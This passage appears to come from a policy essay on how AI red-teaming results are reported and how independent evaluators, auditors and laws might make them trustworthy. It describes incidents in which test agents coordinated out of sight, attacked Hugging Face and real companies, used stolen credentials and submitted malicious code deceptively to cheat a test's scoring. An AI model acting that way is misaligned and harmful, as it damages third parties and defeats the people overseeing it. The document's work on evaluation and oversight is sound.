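| Breach | Assistant gives a planted confidential record to an unauthorised person; two people check | 3 clients breached, 2 of them through the same flaw in the shared supplier's assistant |
| Budget and stopping rule | 300 attempts per client, continuing after any breach | 300 at 11 clients, 110 at the other |
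| Successful attempts | Count for every client | 2, 9 and 41 at the breached clients, none elsewhere |
| Positive control | 5 campaigns against an assistant with a planted flaw | Flaw found in 4 |
| Decision threshold | Say "most clients" only if at least 10 of 12 are breached | Not met |
| Publication | All totals within 60 days of the year's end | Published on time |
| Withheld | Client names, prompts and transcripts | As planned |

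Readers of the original announcement knew only that the breach rate was above zero. With this form, they know that the testers breached 3 of the 12 clients, or 4 if the unfinished test would have ended in a breach. That is a rate of 25 or 33 percent, so the firm could not break into most of its clients' assistants within 300 attempts. The counts of successful attempts also show that one client was much easier to breach than the other two. The four other clients that use the shared supplier's assistant can see from the form that they may be vulnerable too.

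The form also shows a weakness in the eight clean results. If the testers find a flaw four times out of five, as they did in the control campaigns, they probably missed about one vulnerable client. But with only five control campaigns, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 28% to 99%. At 28%, three breaches would suggest that nearly all 11 clients had a flaw.

Other companies can learn less from these results. The 11 finished engagements were neither independent nor randomly chosen. If they had been, the 95% interval for the breach rate would be 6% to 61%.

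Small firms may object to the cost. A competent red team already keeps the records needed for most of this form, but the five control campaigns increase the number of campaigns a firm runs by about 40 percent. A firm that cannot afford them could leave the field blank, and readers would then know to give its clean results little weight.

The longer proposals also try to limit the burden. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, and Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full list of claims may take several hours. Navaie would ask exploratory researchers only to label their conjectures, list uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest, and reserve the full requirements for claims that support deployment or policy decisions. Nobody has yet measured what any of this would cost a small security firm.

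Reporting standards may burden a firm more through competitive disadvantage than through paperwork. A firm that publishes eight clean results has to compete with rivals that advertise only their breaches. Navaie describes a similar disadvantage for the first AI laboratory to adopt strict standards, and suggests making those standards a condition of publication, funding or purchase so that competitors bear the same burden.

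## Who should choose, run and publish the tests

Even if the invented security firm fills in its one-page form honestly, it has still chosen its own clients, run its own attacks and checked its own totals. The usual remedy is to bring in an independent tester, but a tester can be independent in some ways and not in others.

| Part | Problem if an interested party decides | Problem that remains if an outsider decides |
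|---|---|---|
| Who selects the systems | It picks targets that suit its claim | There may be too few targets to generalise from |
| Who pays | The tester wants to be hired again | The tester may have other interests, or make mistakes |
| What access the tester gets | The tester sees the wrong version or incomplete records | The tester can still overlook a kind of attack |
| Who owns the results | Nobody else can recount or rescore them | Related attempts still count for less than independent ones |
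| Who may veto publication | Unwelcome reports disappear | Readers may still misread the reports that appear |

Who chooses, runs and publishes the tests does not change how precise an estimate from a small sample is. Ten failed attacks leave the same upper bound of 26 percent whether an outsider or the developer ran them, though readers have more reason to believe the outsider's count.

A lack of independence at one step can also cancel the benefits of independence at the others. Suppose a charity pays ten expert teams to test one model each, and each team has a 30 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If the developers can veto publication and always block reports of serious flaws, the public will see about seven reports, all clean. Readers would probably trust those reports more than the developers' own, so they would be more misled than if the developers had selectively published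 their own tests.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI investigated the attack and invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine it too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report and the two groups' 91-page report came out on the same day in August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the outside work a "third-party assessment" and says it informed the company's own analysis.

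METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI, about a period that OpenAI defined (June 26 to July 13) |
| Pay | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Access | Six days on site for three investigators, about 1,300 transcripts and in-depth conversations with nine researchers |
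| No access | The main model involved, and OpenAI's internal systems except through requests for data |
| Publication | METR could describe the terms in outline, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

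METR could count the participants only because OpenAI gave it better data. At first it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show what share of agents joined the attack, because it would leave out most of those that stayed away. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

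The 700 attackers were 58 percent of the agents on the board, but a much smaller share of all the agents in the test. METR says only that OpenAI launched "at least tens of thousands", and that the company removed some quantitative details as intellectual property. If there were 20,000 agents, 3.5 percent of them joined the attack. The attackers also recruited and gave orders to one another, so their decisions weren't independent, and they are closer to a single trial than to 700 for estimating how often such an attack would happen again.

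The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had itself called for investigations into how training and deployment produce the "motives" behind such incidents. METR also couldn't experiment on the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

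Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

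OpenAI could remove material from METR's report, but METR says at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It writes in a footnote that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

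On the forum LessWrong, where a copy of the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader commented that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Others criticised its narrow scope. One reply pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its data was insufficient, and another reader thought the report was much better than the company's account alone.

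The first critic is right about the veto and the dependence, but "in any sense" goes too far. METR took no fee, obtained data that changed its findings, and published conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI. Its analysis was fairly independent, but it had much less independence over scope and publication rights. Readers can tell this because METR disclosed the terms.

### One testing firm, four developers

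Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, had a central role in another incident that summer. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a model had to help a malicious employee break into a fictional company's database. Irregular had accidentally left internet access on, and the company's invented name matched a real website's address. In a few runs, models attacked the real site.

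The public learned of this in stages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests within about a week. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 the firm declined to say whether other clients were affected, because its investigation was ongoing. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacks happened in May and that Irregular had told the developers about them in late July. Google had not thought the hacks required public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

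Irregular explained the cause, the steps it had taken and the weaknesses in its monitoring. It also wrote that incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". But it did not publish the number of incidents or simulations, so outsiders cannot check the rate, which would fit eight incidents in more than 80,000 simulations or 80 in more than 800,000.

The rate may also use the wrong denominator. Irregular says the problem came from a single scenario, and most of its simulations may have used others. If one simulation in 100 used the faulty scenario, the rate within that scenario could have been almost 1 in 100. A table showing how often each model ran the scenario with internet access, and how often it attacked the real site, would have settled this. It would also have let readers compare several developers' models under the same conditions, which is rarely possible.

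Constantin argues that these events were mainly one supplier's mistake, and that four separate announcements made them look like four developers losing control of their models. Statistically, the four developers are closer to one site than to four. Irregular also says the attacks show nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it.

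That explains how the models reached real targets, but not everything they did there. Martin notes that Anthropic said one of its models went to "extensive lengths" to upload a malicious software package, which then ran on 15 real systems. Irregular had told reporters that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action".

Other critics focused on containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at a policy institute, who called blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the competing testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and said the industry probably needed new best practices.

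Irregular says it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. This is a reasonable courtesy to clients, but it let the companies with the most to lose influence when the public heard from the tester. Irregular was also investigating its own mistake, so while an outside tester can correct for a developer's interest in the result, someone else has to check the tester.

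### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to explain what the records mean. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about such conversations.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company says that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

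The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

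OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to discipline someone who shares trade secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they don't know what they are allowed to share. A written agreement could reduce this risk by listing what staff may discuss with an evaluator and naming someone who can settle unclear cases quickly.

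### Auditors, safe harbours and lotteries

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

An auditor with access to a developer's complete records could compare them with the published results and find the tests the developer left out. This would address selective disclosure directly, but only if the auditor's job includes looking for missing tests. An auditor who only checks the published numbers could approve three accurate reports while nine others remain unpublished.

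Outside researchers who have no contract with the developer may lose their accounts or be sued if they attack a model without permission. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection (a "safe harbour") for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer that may be affected.

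A safe harbour gives the developer less control over who tests and what becomes public. The resulting reports do not give a failure rate, because people who find nothing rarely file one. A thousand reports could come from 2,000 attempts or 2 million. They would still help developers fix flaws.

Choosing the published results at random would help readers estimate rates. Suppose the invented security firm could publish only three of its 12 reports, an outsider chose them at random, and all three described breaches. If only three clients had been breached, the chance of drawing exactly those three reports would be 1 in 220. From the three published breaches, readers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least six of the 12 clients had been breached. When the firm picks the reports itself, readers can conclude only that at least three were.

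The lottery needs rules about refusals. If a client can withhold consent after its report is drawn, and the firm then draws another, the published reports are no longer a random sample. The firm should ask for consent before testing starts and publish the number of refusals.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign and pay the testers. A tester's income would then no longer depend on satisfying the client. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

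The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the pooled payment achieved by itself. A measurement of chimney smoke is easier to repeat than a creative attack on an AI model, so rechecking might work less well for red teaming.

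### Cost, secrecy, capture and scarce expertise

METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, excluding salaries. That is 0.08 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million annually. A company that size could afford several such investigations, but a start-up with one chatbot could not. The expensive requirements should therefore apply to the largest developers, while small vendors could publish basic counts and let an outsider check a few at random.

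Developers also worry about exposing secrets, which CSET considers understandable. But an auditor can see material that the public cannot. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a confidential review of safety claims in which reviewers would also check whether the material is sensitive enough to justify the secrecy, rather than take the developer's word for it.

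Capture means that an auditor comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Refusing payment does not fully prevent it. METR charged no fee, but it still had to consider whether OpenAI and other companies would give it access in the future. Assigning auditors by lot or giving them a legal right of access would help, because a company could no longer punish a critical auditor by choosing a friendlier one. Auditors might still hope for a job at the company later, so they should also disclose such ties.

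The hardest objection to requiring more outside tests is that there are too few qualified testers. Four of the largest developers relied on the same firm, Irregular, for some of their most difficult tests. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves at least thousands of simulations. Requiring many more tests before there are enough qualified testers could lead to quick, shallow testing. AI agents can do some of the work, as they did for METR, but someone then has to check it. Phasing in the requirement would give testers time to train, and developers could ease the shortage immediately by allowing more than three days for each evaluation.

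### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to give the number of attempts or list every test, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition might cover a developer that advertises a clean result while hiding a serious breach.

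The law lets developers remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must explain the removals as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover details that the public never saw. The law's definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a test model breaking into three companies without hurting anyone.

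The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company who have the power to act. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among those recipients. Whether the law is relevant to the OpenAI dismissals depends on facts that neither side has made public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. Those records would have preserved the denominators without making them public. The state later amended the law to follow California's approach of published frameworks and summaries, but with a shorter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents, at 72 hours.

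Illinois goes further on independence. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Senate Bill 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits reveal about red teaming will depend on what auditors check. A developer can follow its safety framework and still publish only its best results, so a compliance audit alone would not supply the missing counts.

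In the European Union, developers can sign the Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act, including its rules on adversarial testing. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by those rules. They also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, a limited form of safe harbour.

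The code comes closest to dealing with selected examples. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random samples are much better evidence than examples the developer picked, but if all five were harmless, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as 45 percent. The office can require more samples to narrow that range, but the public is entitled to a summary at most.
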